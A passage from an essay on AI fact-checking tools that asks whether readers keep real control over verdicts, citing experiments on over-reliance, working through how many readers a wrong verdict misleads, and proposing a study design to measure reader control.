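Aletheia's discussion hub lets people argue about a claim, but Sallami and Aïmeur describe no step in which comments or votes change the verdict. Even if commenters show that a "real" verdict is wrong, the next person to check the claim can still get the same verdict. Participants also worried that hostile users or bots would take over the hub. Community Notes guards against this by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, a safeguard that a simple vote lacks.

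When a dispute shows that a verdict was wrong, the people who saw that verdict should also be told. Aïmeur and colleagues argue that developers have an ethical duty to tell users when a verdict changes. To do that, a tool has to record who saw which verdict, and some readers would not want a company to keep a list of every claim they doubted.

### Is the reader's control only a formality?

A reader in a hurry may adopt the tool's suggestion, whatever it is. The tool's makers would then have much of a platform's influence but less of its responsibility, even though the reader formally makes the final decision.

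Good evidence supports this worry. The personal AI swayed people even though it was only predicting their own opinions. Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues used 36% of the wrong verdicts, even though they could open the evidence with one click and had minutes to read it. Far fewer people would check the evidence on a real feed.

Suppose 1,000 parents see a wrong verdict of "true" on the sober post. Four in five of those who open the laboratory's report notice the mistake, and everybody else accepts the verdict. If 64% open the report, 488 parents are misled. If only 20% open it, 840 are misled, even though the tool and the evidence are the same.

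But control comes in degrees. People in that experiment used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, so they were not accepting everything. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of people checking data-driven articles, 13 of 22 participants let AI make the first assessment but made the final decision themselves. Participants with the most experience of data and AI relied on AI least. These studies were small, and participants knew that researchers were studying how they check facts, so they were probably more careful than usual.

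Giving readers a choice has some value even if most of them ignore it. When a post stays up, one parent can still open the report and tell the others, which automatic removal would prevent. But this protects the majority only if somebody checks and the correction spreads.

An experiment could measure how much control readers really have. Researchers would randomly give people no tool, the evidence alone, a verdict alone, or both, and make some of the verdicts wrong. The posts would appear in an ordinary feed, most of them true, and nobody would have to respond to them. Three results would matter most:

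| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People follow wrong verdicts as often with evidence as without it | The evidence gives no protection, and the tool is in effect making the call |
| Evidence alone improves discernment as much as evidence with a verdict | The tool can drop the verdict at no cost |
| People follow wrong verdicts more often after several months | Readers are gradually giving up control |

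The researchers could then take the tool away and test everyone again to see whether anyone had learned to check claims without it. Existing experiments contain only parts of this design. Warren and colleagues included wrong verdicts but gave every participant evidence. Epstein and colleagues had a group that saw no warnings, but the warnings they showed the other participants were all correct.
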